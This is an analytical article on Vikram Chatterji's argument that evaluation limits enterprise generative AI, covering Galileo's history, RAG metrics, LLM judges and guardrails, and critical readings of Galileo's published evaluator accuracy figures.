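# Vikram Chatterji's view that evaluation is the bottleneck to enterprise generative AI

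## Chatterji's argument and how it changed, 2023 to 2026

Vikram Chatterji co-founded Galileo, a company that sells software for checking the output of AI systems. Since 2023 he has argued, in blog posts and interviews, that companies struggle to put generative AI to work because they cannot tell whether its output is good enough. Generative AI here means large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text that write a reply to whatever a user types, and the applications that companies build on them, such as a bank's customer-service chatbot. Chatterji thinks companies lack evaluation, a repeatable measurement of whether an application's output or action is good enough for its purpose. People in the industry call such a measurement an "eval".

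### Why these applications are hard to test

A programmer who writes a function to compute sales tax knows what it should return for a $100 purchase, so she can write a test that compares the result with that number and rerun it after every change. A language model picks each word from a range of likely ones, so the same question can produce a different answer each time. Engineers call such software nondeterministic. The bigger problem is that there is often no single right answer to compare with. A hundred differently worded summaries of a customer's complaint can all be good, but a test that checked for an exact match with one stored summary would fail nearly all of them.

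Chatterji added two further difficulties in a late-2024 episode of Chain of Thought, a podcast hosted by a Galileo employee. The first is that data scientists are used to test sets and experiments, but some 30 million software developers can now call a language model from their code, and most of them have never had to assemble a test set. The second is that what counts as "good" output depends on the use. Even hallucination, meaning output that is false or that the supplied source material does not support, is welcome in a poem. A chatbot that advises patients may look like one that sells shoes, but its developers also have to consider privacy law and people's health.

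An evaluator scores an application's outputs and can be a person, a rule in code, or a model. Developers use the term LLM-as-a-judge for prompting one large language model to score another's output. The judge can be wrong too, so developers also have to test it by checking its scores against ground truth, a set of labels that people have accepted as correct.

### From Google to Cisco

Chatterji said in a 2024 episode of The Stack Overflow Podcast, *How to train your dream machine*, that his first language software was a chatbot for teaching mathematics, which he worked on in 2008 as an intern at Carnegie Mellon University. He later headed product management at Google AI, where his team built applications for large companies on BERT, an early Google language model. The team had no metric for the quality of a response, so they spent weeks in spreadsheets marking responses yes, no or maybe.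 He left in February 2021 and started Galileo with Yash Sheth and Atindriyo Sanyal.

Galileo's first product scored the quality of training data. By Chatterji's account, customers began asking for help with generated text instead around mid-2023, and within about a year the product Galileo built for them brought in roughly 90% of the company's revenue. Chatterji was already running a measurement company when generative AI projects arrived, so his view that evaluation is their bottleneck may reflect foresight or a tendency to see problems as measurement problems.

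In April 2026 the networking company Cisco announced that it would buy Galileo. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Cisco did not disclose the price, and CRN's *Cisco To Snap Up AI Observability Startup Galileo Technologies* reported that the deal was expected to close in the fiscal quarter that ended in July. Cisco wanted Galileo for Splunk, its observability software, which records what a running system does so that engineers can find and explain its failures. The purchase has since closed, and Splunk now sells Galileo's product as Splunk Agent Observability.

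So Chatterji was selling a solution the whole time he was describing the problem. Galileo was also involved in producing much of the record of his views. Conor Bronsdon, the host of Chain of Thought, worked for Galileo until late 2025. Galileo then sponsored the show's third season, and the show has billed Chatterji as a co-host. Its page on him, *Vikram Chatterji*, lists five episodes. The Stack Overflow interview, however, had hosts from outside Galileo.

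Chatterji's stake in the claim as a founder does not make it false, but selection bias is a more serious problem. His evidence about companies comes mostly from what customers told Galileo, and companies that contact an evaluation vendor have usually already decided that evaluation is their problem. Companies whose projects failed because they lacked clean data, or because nobody wanted the result, would seldom contact one.

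### The argument in steps

Laid out in order, the position runs roughly like this:

1. A company will not release an AI application until it trusts the outputs.
2. It cannot trust outputs that it has no way of measuring.
3. The usual ways of measuring, human review and LLM judges, are too slow, too costly or too inaccurate at the scale of real use.
4. So applications that work as demonstrations never get to customers.

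Chatterji calls the place where they end up "almost-production land", a phrase AIM Research quoted around the time of Galileo's October 2024 funding round. The first two steps are hard to dispute for a bank or a hospital, but a shoe shop might reasonably release first and watch what happens.

Most of the argument's weight rests on the inadequacy of the usual methods. Judging by humans or by language models is "expensive, slow and does not scale", Chatterji said in SiliconANGLE's *AI observability firm Galileo raises $45M to improve AI model accuracy* (2024). A year later he was more specific: in a late-2025 episode of Chain of Thought he put a typical judge at about 70% accurate, and said that teams usually check only around 10% of their traffic because more would cost too much. (He does not want people out of the process altogether. On the Stack Overflow podcast he recommended that experts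 read 50 to 100 suspect responses and adjust the system from there.)

Cost and speed support the conclusion less than they seem to. An application has no live traffic before release, so the cost of scoring all of it cannot delay the release unless the company insists on complete live checking from the first day. A tenth of the traffic is also a sizable sample. A random thousand responses will give the failure rate to within about three percentage points, whether the application answers ten thousand questions or ten million. Full coverage matters for guardrails, which check outputs live and can block or change them, because any output that isn't checked goes through.

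A company with an inaccurate evaluator, however, does not know whether its application is ready, and a larger sample only makes the wrong estimate more precise. If Chatterji is right about why projects stall before release, inaccurate evaluation has to be the main reason.

### How the emphasis moved

In *Introducing the Hallucination Index*, the 2023 post that launched Galileo's ranking of language models, Sheth, Sanyal and Chatterji wrote that fear of hallucinations was "the biggest hurdle" for the company teams they talked to. They also listed some causes of hallucinations, which concern the models rather than anyone's testing: a model may lack the capacity to memorize everything it was fed, and its training data may be mistaken or out of date.

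By spring 2024, Chatterji was complaining that evaluation tools were missing. "There's no real evaluation layer in the GenAI stack today," he said in Cerebral Valley's *Galileo's GenAI Studio is taking model evals to the next level*, and "you can't fix what you can't measure". Applications had also grown more complicated. Many used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches relevant text and gives it to the model with the question. A bad answer might then come from the prompt, the model, the search or the documents, and an evaluation that scored only the final answer would not show the developer which one to fix.

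The name "measurement problem" came from a New York Times article, "AI Has a Measurement Problem", which Chatterji praised on The Stack Overflow Podcast for pointing out that companies launch models on the strength of public tests that can be gamed. By October Galileo was advertising that it had been solving AI's measurement problem since 2021. *Announcing our Series B, Evaluation Intelligence Platform*, by Chatterji, Sheth and Sanyal, applies the phrase to testing applications rather than comparing models. It makes three complaints: language AI lacked good metrics, every use needs its own measurements, and existing methods could not keep up with the volume of a live product.

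Around the start of 2025, Chatterji's advice shifted to managers. Chain of Thought rebroadcast an interview from another podcast, Dev Interrupted. According to the show's summary, he told engineering leaders to establish clear evaluation frameworks, choose AI projects by business need and consider their company's culture. The summary is in the show's words, and it lists evaluation alongside project selection without recommending that leaders use evaluation to choose projects.

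Agents, AI systems that plan and use tools to finish a task in several steps, came next. Chain of Thought described a 2025 episode with the Galileo founders as being about going beyond evaluation at a single point in time to continuous reliability. Metacast's *Vikram Chatterji, Co-Founder & CEO, Galileo* (2025) still lists an older theme, diagnosing and reducing hallucination, among the topics of a September 2025 interview.

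Late in 2025 Chatterji brought his argument together under the term "eval engineering", by which he meant building, correcting and running evaluators as a discipline of its own. He told Chain of Thought that after a developer writes a judge, it still needs testing, correction by people who know the business, and eventually conversion into a small language model trained to score outputs more cheaply and quickly than a large one. Galileo calls its small evaluation models Luna. He expected companies to start hiring eval engineers, people with a feel for the product who can also write the code.

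Chatterji now talked of giving companies "trust and control" as well as measurement. Control means acting on a score while the agent is still running, by stopping it or sending it down another path. Galileo had sold a product for blocking harmful responses since spring 2024, but with agents the idea became central to its pitch. An agent can do damage several steps before it produces a final answer. Chatterji guessed that perhaps a quarter of a company's evaluations would become guardrails. A likely example is a bank's check on its own lending or card policies. He also sensibly conceded that some controls need only a plain condition in code, with no evaluation, so the argument for measurement can't by itself justify everything that "control" covers.

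### Cost per success

In 2026 the subject became money, and colleagues at Galileo's new owner took it up. Lord, in *Measure AI by Cost-Per-Outcome*, an article on Splunk's site, proposes dividing the cost of an attempt by the rate at which attempts succeed. The reasoning is short. If a company makes *N* attempts at a cost of *c* each, and a share *p* of them succeed, it has spent *cN* and has *pN* successes to show for it, so

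cost per success = *c* / *p*.

In Lord's example, two of ten tries succeed, so the real cost of each success is five times the sticker price. The idea is widely shared. *Cost per successful task* (Draisma, 2026), written for the rival vendor LangWatch, gives the same formula and applies it to a model that costs $31 an attempt and succeeds 3% of the time, so each correct result costs roughly $1,000.

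Because *p* cannot exceed 1, the cost per success can never be lower than the cost per attempt, but it is easy to set a target that assumes otherwise. If a conversation costs $1.00 and the company is willing to pay up to $2.00 for a success, it meets the target when at least half of the conversations succeed. If a conversation costs $2.00 and the target is $1.00, no success rate is high enough, because each success costs $2.00 even when every conversation succeeds.

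The formula also leaves out the cost of checking. In a November interview with ZDNet Korea (장, 2026, *시스코 부사장 "AI 에이전트, 비용만 보지 말고 사업 가치 따져야"*), Cisco vice president Raja Mukhopadhyay said that companies use AI to verify results as well as to produce them, and that each extra evaluator adds expense and delay. With a checking cost of *v* per attempt, the numerator becomes *c* + *v*. Mukhopadhyay also gave an example of measuring value: an agent that handles 80 of 100 requests, at a value of $10 each, has produced $800. That $800 is an estimate based on a price the company chose, as 장 points out, and is neither revenue nor a saving.

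All of this depends on knowing *p*, which comes from an evaluator. An evaluator that passes bad work raises the apparent success rate and makes the agent look cheaper than it is. Lord acknowledges that the cost is easy to find but that there is no settled standard for measuring the outcome, so the measurement problem remains in the denominator. But a company that asks what each success costs usually has its agent running already. The question has shifted from whether to release an application to whether it is worth what it costs, and an answer to the later question is poor evidence about what blocks release.

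### Three claims that run together

Chatterji shifts between three claims: that companies need evaluation, that the lack of it is their largest obstacle, and that it matters more than how capable the model is. Some of these could be true even if others are false.

Chatterji often says outright that evaluation is necessary, as in "You can't fix what you can't measure." Read literally, he makes the same claim when he says that a company that does not solve the problem gets stuck in "almost-production land". But a project can need evaluation without lacking it. For example, it can require both a good evaluator and a clean database, and lack only the database.

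Chatterji has been inconsistent about whether evaluation is the largest obstacle. The 2023 post put fear of hallucination first, and either a better model or a better test could ease that fear. In the October 2024 post, Chatterji and his colleagues call the lack of testing and measurement "one of the industry's greatest challenges", which leaves room for others as large. He comes closest to calling evaluation the largest obstacle in the late-2025 episode, where he predicts that more agents will go into production in 2026 and says this will be "only because" more people work out eval engineering. This is a spoken forecast, and he had a stake in it because he was launching a course in the subject. In the same conversation he expects standards for connecting agents to mature and more attention to how agents prove their identity to other systems, so "only" was probably stronger than he meant.

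The claim that evaluation matters more than model capability comes mostly from other people at the company. Chatterji came closest to it on The Stack Overflow Podcast, where he called the model a "super commoditized, small part of the entire system". He contrasted it with the data, the prompt and the search components, which one tunes through evaluation. Lacey (2025) makes the claim more bluntly in *The Hidden Cost of Agentic AI*, a Galileo post that Splunk refreshed in June 2026. After citing figures on abandoned projects, Lacey says that none of them is a model problem and calls them "visibility problems". A few paragraphs later, Lacey cites RAND research that traces failures to the wrong choice of problem, the wrong data and weak infrastructure. Better visibility might expose some of these causes sooner, but it would not supply the right data.

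Chatterji's own work fits poorly with the blunt version of his argument. The Hallucination Index ranked models, which would be of little use if the choice of model hardly mattered. Galileo's evaluators also depended on having a capable enough model. Chatterji told Chain of Thought that Galileo first tried to build small evaluators with BERT, but found that it did not generalize as well as much larger models. A larger Llama model, from Meta, was far more accurate but too slow and expensive to offer to every developer.

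## Evaluation-driven development and the Mastering RAG guidance

Chatterji's argument comes with a working method, which developers call evaluation-driven development. They build an AI application by letting measured results decide each change, both before and after release. On Chain of Thought, Chatterji described a loop in which a team logs its data, runs evals on the logs, fixes the agent and monitors it again. In full, the loop runs like this:

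1. Log what each user asked, what the application fetched or did, and what it replied.
2. Score the logged outputs.
3. Look for patterns among the failures.
4. Change one thing, such as the prompt.
5. Score again on the same questions.
6. Release the new version if it did better.
7. Monitor it in use.
8. Turn each new kind of failure into a test, and start again.

The fourth step takes some discipline. If a developer changes the prompt and the search settings together and the score improves, they won't know which change helped or whether one did harm.

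The case that opens Bhavsar (2026), *What is Eval Engineering?*, illustrates the last step. In November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was flying to his grandmother's funeral, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline's policy required customers to request the discount before travelling. A team working in this way would add Moffatt's question and the correct answer to its test set, then run the question against every later version of the chatbot.

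The evaluation loop can be completed only after release, which is a problem for the claim that a lack of evaluation prevents release. In *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*, Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024) reported on three RAG applications, including a tutor they piloted in a university unit with 200 students. They concluded that developers can validate such a system only while it is operating, because they can't collect real users' questions beforehand. If so, a company that insists on measuring first is waiting for evidence it can get only by releasing the application. Chatterji avoids this problem in *Can Your AI Strategy Be Future Proof?* by suggesting that companies roll an application out to 1% of customers, then 5%, then 10%, and learn at each stage. A company then needs only enough trust in the application to release it to the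 first 1%.

### Where the name comes from

Evaluation-driven development is not Chatterji's idea alone. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation-Driven Development of LLM Agents*, adapted it from test-driven development, in which a programmer writes a test, watches it fail, and then writes code until it passes. They also drew on behavior-driven development, which phrases tests as scenarios that a customer could read. They argue that both older methods assume that requirements stay fixed and that every test has a yes-or-no result. Neither assumption suits agents, so their version continues evaluation after release and uses the results to revise the prompts, tools and tests. They reviewed 134 academic sources and 27 tools, but they support their claim that the method suits agents better than the older two with argument in the paper's background section.

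An article from the technical publisher O'Reilly presents evaluation-driven development as the way out of "POC purgatory", where a team has an impressive proof of concept but no working product. Chatterji's "almost-production land" describes much the same situation. The writers, who teach a course on the subject, say that people building machine-learning products have worked this way for a couple of decades.

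Their example is an education startup whose application answers students' questions about course material. The team generated about 50 test questions, and subject experts marked each reply as helpful or not and gave reasons. The application handled course content well but course timelines badly, so the team knew what to fix next. It then generated 100 interactions and built its test set from those an expert accepted. Some good replies were worded differently from the stored answers, so the team had to adjust its thresholds. According to a footnote, the startup is a composite of several real projects. The story explains the method well, but it can't count as a real case of the method working. It also ends before any student uses the product.

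The phrase reached Galileo's podcast, Chain of Thought, in early 2025, when the show rebroadcast Chatterji's Dev Interrupted interview as *AI in 2025*. The episode's full title includes "The Rise of Evaluation-Driven Development". In the interview, Chatterji said that engineers building agents kept asking him what a unit test or a regression test would now be, and that the answer was evals.

### Two halves and seven failures

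Galileo's most detailed instructions for the loop concern RAG. The company published a free e-book, *Mastering RAG*, and a series of blog posts under the same name. Pratik Bhavsar, an engineer who moved from Galileo to Splunk with the acquisition, wrote most of this material. Splunk's *Pratik Bhavsar's Blog Posts* credits him with five technical books, on subjects including RAG and eval engineering. The guidance applies Chatterji's approach, but its technical judgments are Bhavsar's.

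A developer building a RAG system first splits the documents into chunks. An embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a user asks a question, the system converts it the same way, finds the *k* chunks whose lists are closest to the question's, and passes them to a language model with an instruction to answer from them. Developers call *k* the "top-k" setting. The retrieval half of the system finds the chunks, and the generation half writes the answer.

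Barnett and colleagues identified seven ways a RAG system can fail. Bhavsar's *Mastering RAG* guide to system architecture repeated them and credited the study. In *4 Key RAG Metrics to Improve Retrieval and Generation*, a 2026 rewrite of his advice, Bhavsar sorted them into three retrieval failures and four generation failures. In retrieval, the documents may not contain the answer, the right chunk may rank too low for the search to return it, or the software may drop that chunk after the search finds it but before the model reads it, perhaps for lack of space. In generation, the model may overlook an answer it has received, ignore a requested format such as a table, give the wrong level of detail, or leave out part of the answer.

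Sorting the failures is useful because changing the prompt can't help a model that never received the answer. But the division is less clear than Bhavsar suggests. Better search can't find a document that doesn't exist, and Barnett and colleagues worried that when content was missing, the model might answer anyway instead of responding "I don't know", which is at least partly a failure of generation. They also found that models miss answers when the retrieved text is noisy or contradictory, so poor search can cause a failure that Bhavsar attributes to the model.

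### The metrics

Bhavsar's *Mastering RAG* post of February 2024 offered four metrics. The 2026 article keeps two of them and replaces the others.

| Metric | Version | What it compares | Half tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunk attribution | 2024 | Each chunk with the response: did the model use it? | Retrieval, but the model affects the result |
| Chunk utilization | 2024 | Each chunk with the response: how much of its text did the model use? | Retrieval, but the model affects the result |
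| Context relevance | 2026 | All the retrieved text with the question: is there enough to answer it? | Retrieval |
| Chunk relevance | 2026 | Each chunk with the question: could it help? | Retrieval |
| Context adherence | Both | The response with the retrieved text: does the text support what the response says? | Generation |
| Completeness | Both | The response with the retrieved text: did the response include the useful information? | Generation |

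Chunk relevance is an improvement on chunk attribution, the metric it replaced. Chunk attribution gives the same result for a useless chunk as for one that contained the answer but was ignored by the model, so a developer can't tell from a low score whether to fix retrieval or generation. Chunk relevance tests only retrieval. Bhavsar also reworded the definition of completeness. In 2024 it measured how much of the supplied text the model had used, which would penalize a model for ignoring irrelevant passages, but the 2026 definition counts only relevant information.

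In Galileo's *Context Adherence*, an adherence score near 1 means the response contains only information from the retrieved text, and a score near 0 means it probably contains facts from elsewhere. Bhavsar likens adherence to precision and completeness to recall. A response can score well on both and still be false, because neither metric checks whether the retrieved documents are accurate.

### A demonstration with beauty products

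In a tutorial in the 2024 post, Bhavsar built a chatbot for beauty products. He took 500 product descriptions from the shopping site BigBasket, had GPT-3.5 Turbo write five deliberately confusing questions about each product, and drew 100 of the questions at random. He split the descriptions into sentences, put the product's name at the top of each chunk, and retrieved 20 chunks per question. Then he changed one component at a time, using context adherence to guide his choices.

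He began by comparing four embedding models, and the smaller of the two from OpenAI performed best. Switching from sentences to overlapping chunks of 200 characters raised adherence by 4%. Only 8.9% of the retrieved chunks were contributing to answers, so he retrieved 15 instead of 20. Adherence rose from 87.3% to 88.3%, and the cost fell from $0.126 to $0.098. Finally, he tried a newer version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which halved the cost and cut the response time by 22%, but adherence dropped to 84.3%.

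This is a clear lesson in changing one thing at a time, but Bhavsar's closing claim overstates the results. He writes that in an hour he reduced hallucinations, sped up retrieval and halved costs. The half-price version had 84.3% adherence. If the new chunks raised adherence by 4% to 87.3%, it started at around 83% or 84%, so the choice was between noticeably better adherence and half the cost. The reported speedup came from changing the language model, which doesn't affect retrieval.

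The smaller gains could also be due to chance. With 100 questions, a single answer going from wholly unsupported to wholly supported is worth one percentage point. Attribution rose from 8.9% to 12.9% when he retrieved 15 chunks instead of 20, but most of that rise came from retrieving fewer chunks, since the model used about 1.8 chunks per answer before and 1.9 after. If it had used exactly as many as before, attribution would still have risen to 11.9%.

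A more fundamental problem is that Bhavsar picked the winners using Galileo's own score. He reports no ratings from customers or experts, so the tutorial can't show that users would have got better answers. A chatbot could also score well on adherence alone by declining every question, since it would make no unsupported claims. In the one low-scoring answer that Bhavsar examines closely, the chatbot said that a night cream suits all skin types. He says that none of the chunks stated this, but the judge model, explaining its score of zero, wrote that some of the documents did and others didn't. One supporting document is enough, so if the judge read the documents correctly, its score was wrong.

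Bhavsar could also have counted how often the search returned chunks about the right product, without using a judge, because he knew which product description each question came from. Even that would have been an easy test. He told GPT-3.5 to use the exact product name in every question, which customers rarely do, and the same name appeared in the chunks.

The 2026 article keeps the tutorial's sequence and drops the figures. Bhavsar now says as a general rule that mid-sized commercial embedding models often beat both small open-source ones and the largest commercial ones, but he gives no new results to support this. He still recommends choosing an embedding model by context adherence, although he now classifies adherence as a test of generation and has two other metrics for retrieval.

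### The TechABC example

Bhavsar uses a fictional company, TechABC, to show how the newer metrics locate a fault. A user asks for its revenue growth rate in fiscal year 2024, and the search returns three chunks. One describes TechABC as a designer of graphics chips based in New York. Another gives its 2024 revenue as $60.9 billion, up 126% from the previous year. The last is about its gaming products. The model replies that TechABC designs graphics chips and is based in New York.

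Bhavsar puts context relevance at about 0.4 and context adherence at about 0.3. Two of the three chunks are irrelevant, so he attributes the problem to the embedding model and rules out the language model and the prompt.

Bhavsar's own definitions imply high scores for both context relevance and context adherence. Context relevance measures whether the retrieved text as a whole contains enough to answer the question, and it does, because the second chunk has the figure. Context adherence should be close to 1 because the first chunk supports everything in the reply. Bhavsar defends the low adherence score by arguing that the reply isn't grounded in the part of the text that mattered. That objection is about whether the reply answers the question, which adherence was never meant to measure. He gives no score for completeness, but it should be near 0 because the reply omits the one relevant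 fact.

With those scores, the fault is in generation. This is the fourth failure on Bhavsar's list, where the answer is in the context but the model doesn't use it. Splunk uses almost the same example in its documentation for completeness, in which a model describes a product correctly but leaves out half of what the retrieved sentence says. The model scores perfectly on adherence but low on completeness. In its overview of the RAG evaluators, Splunk recommends changing the prompt when this happens.

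Bhavsar is partly right. Two of the three chunks were irrelevant, which is a mediocre search result, and they may have distracted the model. Splunk's *Context relevance* treats this as a separate problem, low context precision, and recommends better filters, reranking or a lower top-k. His 0.4 is close to the share of relevant chunks, one in three, so he may have confused precision with relevance. A developer could test whether the irrelevant chunks distracted the model by running it again with only the second chunk. If it then answers 126%, the irrelevant chunks were at least part of the problem, and if it still fails, the fault is in the prompt or the model.

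A developer who accepted the article's diagnosis would replace the embedding model and re-index every document, and could well get the same useless reply. One who followed Splunk's advice for low context relevance might even raise top-k and give the model more irrelevant text. The scores may be invented for the illustration, in which case the mistake is Bhavsar's and not the evaluators'. Still, a team in this position would have plenty of measurements and the wrong idea of what to fix. Anyone who read the reply next to the three chunks would see the problem. *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products*, on hamel.dev, recommends starting from the failures rather than from generic metrics.

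### Eval engineering

Chatterji's eval engineering applies the same loop to the evaluators. On Chain of Thought, he called an eval "almost like a mini app within an app", with its own prompt and data to maintain.

Chatterji said that part of "step zero", which precedes the other steps, is deciding which evals to build by finding out how the application fails. He dismissed correctness and toxicity as frivolous choices that don't address the real problems. It's good advice, though Splunk's catalogue still includes a correctness evaluator.

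The team then writes a judge. Galileo's *Eval Engineering* lists three ingredients: a language model, a prompt, and a reference set of examples for testing the judge's accuracy. Chatterji said that product managers and subject experts often create the judges because they know the business, but that they have little practice writing prompts, so Galileo's software drafts the prompt from their description.

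Next, experts correct the judge by reviewing its scores and explaining in ordinary language where it went wrong. A bank's expert might point out that "CC" stands for credit card, or supply an internal policy that no public model has seen. The software then rewrites the judge's prompt to match. Chatterji said that four or five comments are enough for a fairly high degree of accuracy. To confirm that, a team needs many examples that were not used in the correction. If a judge agrees with the experts on 95 out of 100 new examples, its true accuracy could reasonably be from about 89% to 98%.

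Each correction also produces a label, since the expert has recorded what the score should have been. In the third step, the team uses these labels to train a small evaluation model that outputs only a score, in one or a few words. The model will also learn any errors in the labels. If the experts mostly comment on scores that look wrong, the training data will contain too many unusual cases.

After a team corrects an evaluator, its new scores are no longer directly comparable with its old ones. Suppose a team corrects its judge in March and sees better scores in April. The application may have improved, or the judge may have become more lenient. The team can't tell which until it rescores February's outputs with the corrected judge.

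Last, the team turns its most important evaluators into guardrails. Chatterji would rank all the evaluators by priority, and he expects about a quarter to qualify. Galileo's *Agent Observability and the Eval-to-Guardrail Lifecycle* describes how the criteria and thresholds that a team used in testing become rules that the software enforces on live requests. Bhavsar's *What Is a Guardrail in AI?* adds that a guardrail needs a fallback and has to deliver a consistent verdict before the user sees the output, whereas an ordinary evaluation can run later and more slowly.

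A rule's importance alone doesn't justify turning its evaluator into a guardrail, because a guardrail's false alarms block good responses to customers. Suppose 1% of an application's responses break a rule, and an evaluator catches 95% of those but also flags 5% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 responses, it will block 95 bad ones and 495 good ones, so about five of every six blocked responses will be good. A bank might accept that for advice that breaks its lending policy, especially if the fallback is to pass the customer to a person. For a chatbot's tone of voice, it would do better to run the evaluator offline and review the results weekly.

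## Tests of how accurate and how cheap automatic evaluators are

On Chain of Thought, Chatterji said that a typical judge, even one built on GPT-5, is 70% accurate, that a few comments from an expert raise the accuracy to about 95%, and that teams score 10% of traffic. He cited no study for any of these figures. The host attributed the 70% to research and mentioned Shreya Shankar's work at Berkeley, but neither the host nor Chatterji named a paper or a task. The 95% is Chatterji's own account of how well a Galileo feature works, and he put the number of comments at "three or four" once and "four or five" another time. The 10% comes from his conversations with teams. Lacey's *Effective Cost, Not Token Count* repeats it as "10% of traffic or less" without a source, while Splunk's current product page, *Eval-G1 evaluation models*, gives 1 to 5%.

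### What an accuracy figure leaves out

An evaluator that is 70% accurate misjudges three responses in ten, and most of those errors may be good responses marked as bad. The 70% figure therefore doesn't support the host Bronsdon's conclusion that three in ten interactions fail and that a company can't necessarily tell which.

Suppose an application gives 10,000 responses, of which 500 are bad, and an evaluator is right 70% of the time on good and bad ones alike. It catches 350 of the bad responses and misses 150, or 1.5% of all responses. It also flags 2,850 of the 9,500 good responses, so about nine in ten of the responses it flags are good. An evaluator that is right 95% of the time catches 475 bad responses and flags 475 good ones, so half of the responses it flags are still good. An evaluator that approves everything is also right 95% of the time, because 95% of the responses are good.

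For this reason, researchers usually report precision, the share of alarms that are real, and recall, the share of bad responses that the evaluator catches. F1 combines them into one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The 95% evaluator in the example has an F1 of only 0.66. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on how to get cited by AI search engines, recommends reporting a judge's results on good and bad cases separately.

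A team that knows these separate rates can correct for a bad judge. If the judge flags a share *f* of all responses, catches a share *r* of the bad ones and wrongly flags a share *a* of the good ones, the true share of bad responses is

*b* = (*f* − *a*) / (*r* − *a*).

The 70% judge flags 32% of responses, so the formula gives (0.32 − 0.30) / (0.70 − 0.30) = 5%, which is correct. A team could therefore, in principle, use a judge this poor to decide whether to release its application, but the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate. If the team thinks that rate is 31% when it is 30%, the estimate falls to 2.6%. Measuring the rate to within one percentage point would take about 8,000 labelled good responses, and a team with that many labels would have little need for the judge. With the 95% evaluator, the same mistake gives an estimate of 3.9%, and about 1,800 labels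 are enough. So Chatterji is right that going from 70% to 95% would matter a great deal, if it happens.

### Galileo's own tests

Galileo's researchers have published tests of their evaluators since 2023. The early tests used models that are long out of date, so they are mostly of interest for their methods.

In *ChainPoll*, Friel and Sanyal (2023) had GPT-3.5 Turbo reason step by step about whether a response contained a hallucination and then answer yes or no. They repeated this, typically five times, and used the share of yes answers as the score, so three out of five gives 0.6. Averaging reduces random variation in the model's answers, but it can't remove a mistake the model makes every time, such as misreading a bank's internal abbreviation.

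The measure of success was AUROC, the chance that an evaluator rates a randomly chosen bad response as more likely to be bad than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect evaluator scores 1. ChainPoll averaged 0.781 over four datasets, against 0.673 for the next best method. GPT-4 alone labeled the responses in two of the datasets. ChainPoll's lowest score, 0.697, was on the dataset with human labels, a collection of ordinary requests to a chatbot.

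The same experiments give some support to Chatterji's view that improving a judge's prompt is worthwhile. Questions in the DROP dataset require some reasoning over a passage, such as subtracting one number from another. The judge scored 0.537 on DROP with a plain step-by-step prompt, barely better than guessing, and 0.794 with a carefully written one. But researchers wrote that prompt themselves rather than deriving it from five comments by a banker.

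A year later, Friel, Belyi and Sanyal (2024), in *RAGBench*, assembled 100,000 examples from 12 datasets, including legal contracts, financial reports and questions about a Jeep owner's manual. GPT-4 labelled them, and its labels agreed with people's on 93% of the Jeep test questions. They trained a small model on part of the data, and it scored between 0.64 and 0.87 on the rest, depending on the dataset, while GPT-3.5 scored between 0.51 and 0.65. The small model had an advantage because GPT-4 had labelled both its training data and the test data. On the Jeep questions it scored 0.64, below the 0.70 scored by RAGAS, a set of prompts for GPT-3.5.

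Galileo's first Luna was a similar model with 440 million parameters. In *Luna*, Belyi, Friel and colleagues (2024) gave it a harder test on RAGTruth, a set of 18,000 AI-written responses in which experts had marked the hallucinations.

| Evaluator | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChainPoll with GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, simply prompted | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
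| Luna | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Llama-2-13B, trained on RAGTruth | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

Nearly half of Luna's alarms were false. On question answering, the only kind of task it was trained for, more than 60% were false. The paper also shows how much an evaluator depends on training on similar material. A version of Luna trained without financial data scored an AUROC of 0.64 on financial questions, and the version trained with it scored 0.82.

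*Luna-2* (Goel, Dsouza and colleagues, 2026) replaced this design with a small general-purpose language model, usually a 3-billion-parameter Llama, and a separate add-on for each metric. The evaluator reads the question, the documents and the answer, and outputs "true" or "false". Its score is the probability of "true" divided by the combined probability of the two words. On context adherence, it scored an F1 of 0.95, against 0.96 for a GPT-4.1 judge that answered three times. The same Llama scored 0.43 without the evaluator training.

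An evaluator that approved every response could also get a high F1 score on this test. The test used about 5,000 RAGBench examples, of which 4,400 were supported by the documents and 600 were not. If F1 was calculated with supported responses as the positive class, approving everything would give a precision of 0.88, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.94. The results for other base models suggest that Goel and colleagues did calculate it this way. Three of the seven had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 1.00, which is almost exactly what approving everything would produce.

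On that reading, the main version of Luna-2, with a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.96, missed roughly 320 of the 600 unsupported responses. Its F1 for finding hallucinations would be about 0.53. The GPT-4.1 judge, which scored 0.96, may have a similar weakness, so the comparison is weak evidence of how good either of them is. Goel and colleagues also describe their test sets as human-annotated, although GPT-4 had labelled RAGBench. Their result for prompt injection, an attempt to make a model disobey its developer's instructions, is more convincing. About 600 of the 2,000 test prompts were attacks, so an evaluator couldn't score well by giving the same answer every time. Luna-2 scored 0.94 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.97.

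Galileo also used its metrics to rank models in the Hallucination Index. Because the ranking relies on the metrics, it can't show that they are accurate. In the 2023 edition, GPT-4 led on questions with retrieved text, scoring 0.76 to 0.75 for a version of GPT-3.5, VentureBeat reported. The 2024 edition used GPT-4o to score 22 models, and several got perfect marks on part of the test, according to SiliconANGLE's *Midrange and open-source large language models earn top marks* (2024). Sheth and colleagues said they had checked the metrics against thousands of human evaluations, and asked readers not to take the results "as gospel".

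### Tests by other researchers

*LettuceDetect* (2025) introduces a competing trained detector and reports an F1 of 0.79 for it on RAGTruth, against 0.65 for Luna. The Luna figures match those in Galileo's paper (Belyi and colleagues) to the last decimal, so the LettuceDetect team probably copied them instead of running Luna again, which means the comparison isn't an independent check on Luna.

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) compares five detectors, one of them an LLM judge, on hallucinations that arose naturally in RAG systems. None reached an F1 of 0.7. On a new benchmark with longer documents, every detector's F1 was 0.09 to 0.23 lower when the retrieved text exceeded 5,000 characters, about two pages. The detectors did considerably better on HaluEval, whose creators had asked a model to write the hallucinations. Friel and Sanyal had rejected HaluEval in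 2023 because the invented answers in one part of it averaged 66 characters and the correct ones 14, so a detector could do well just by measuring length.

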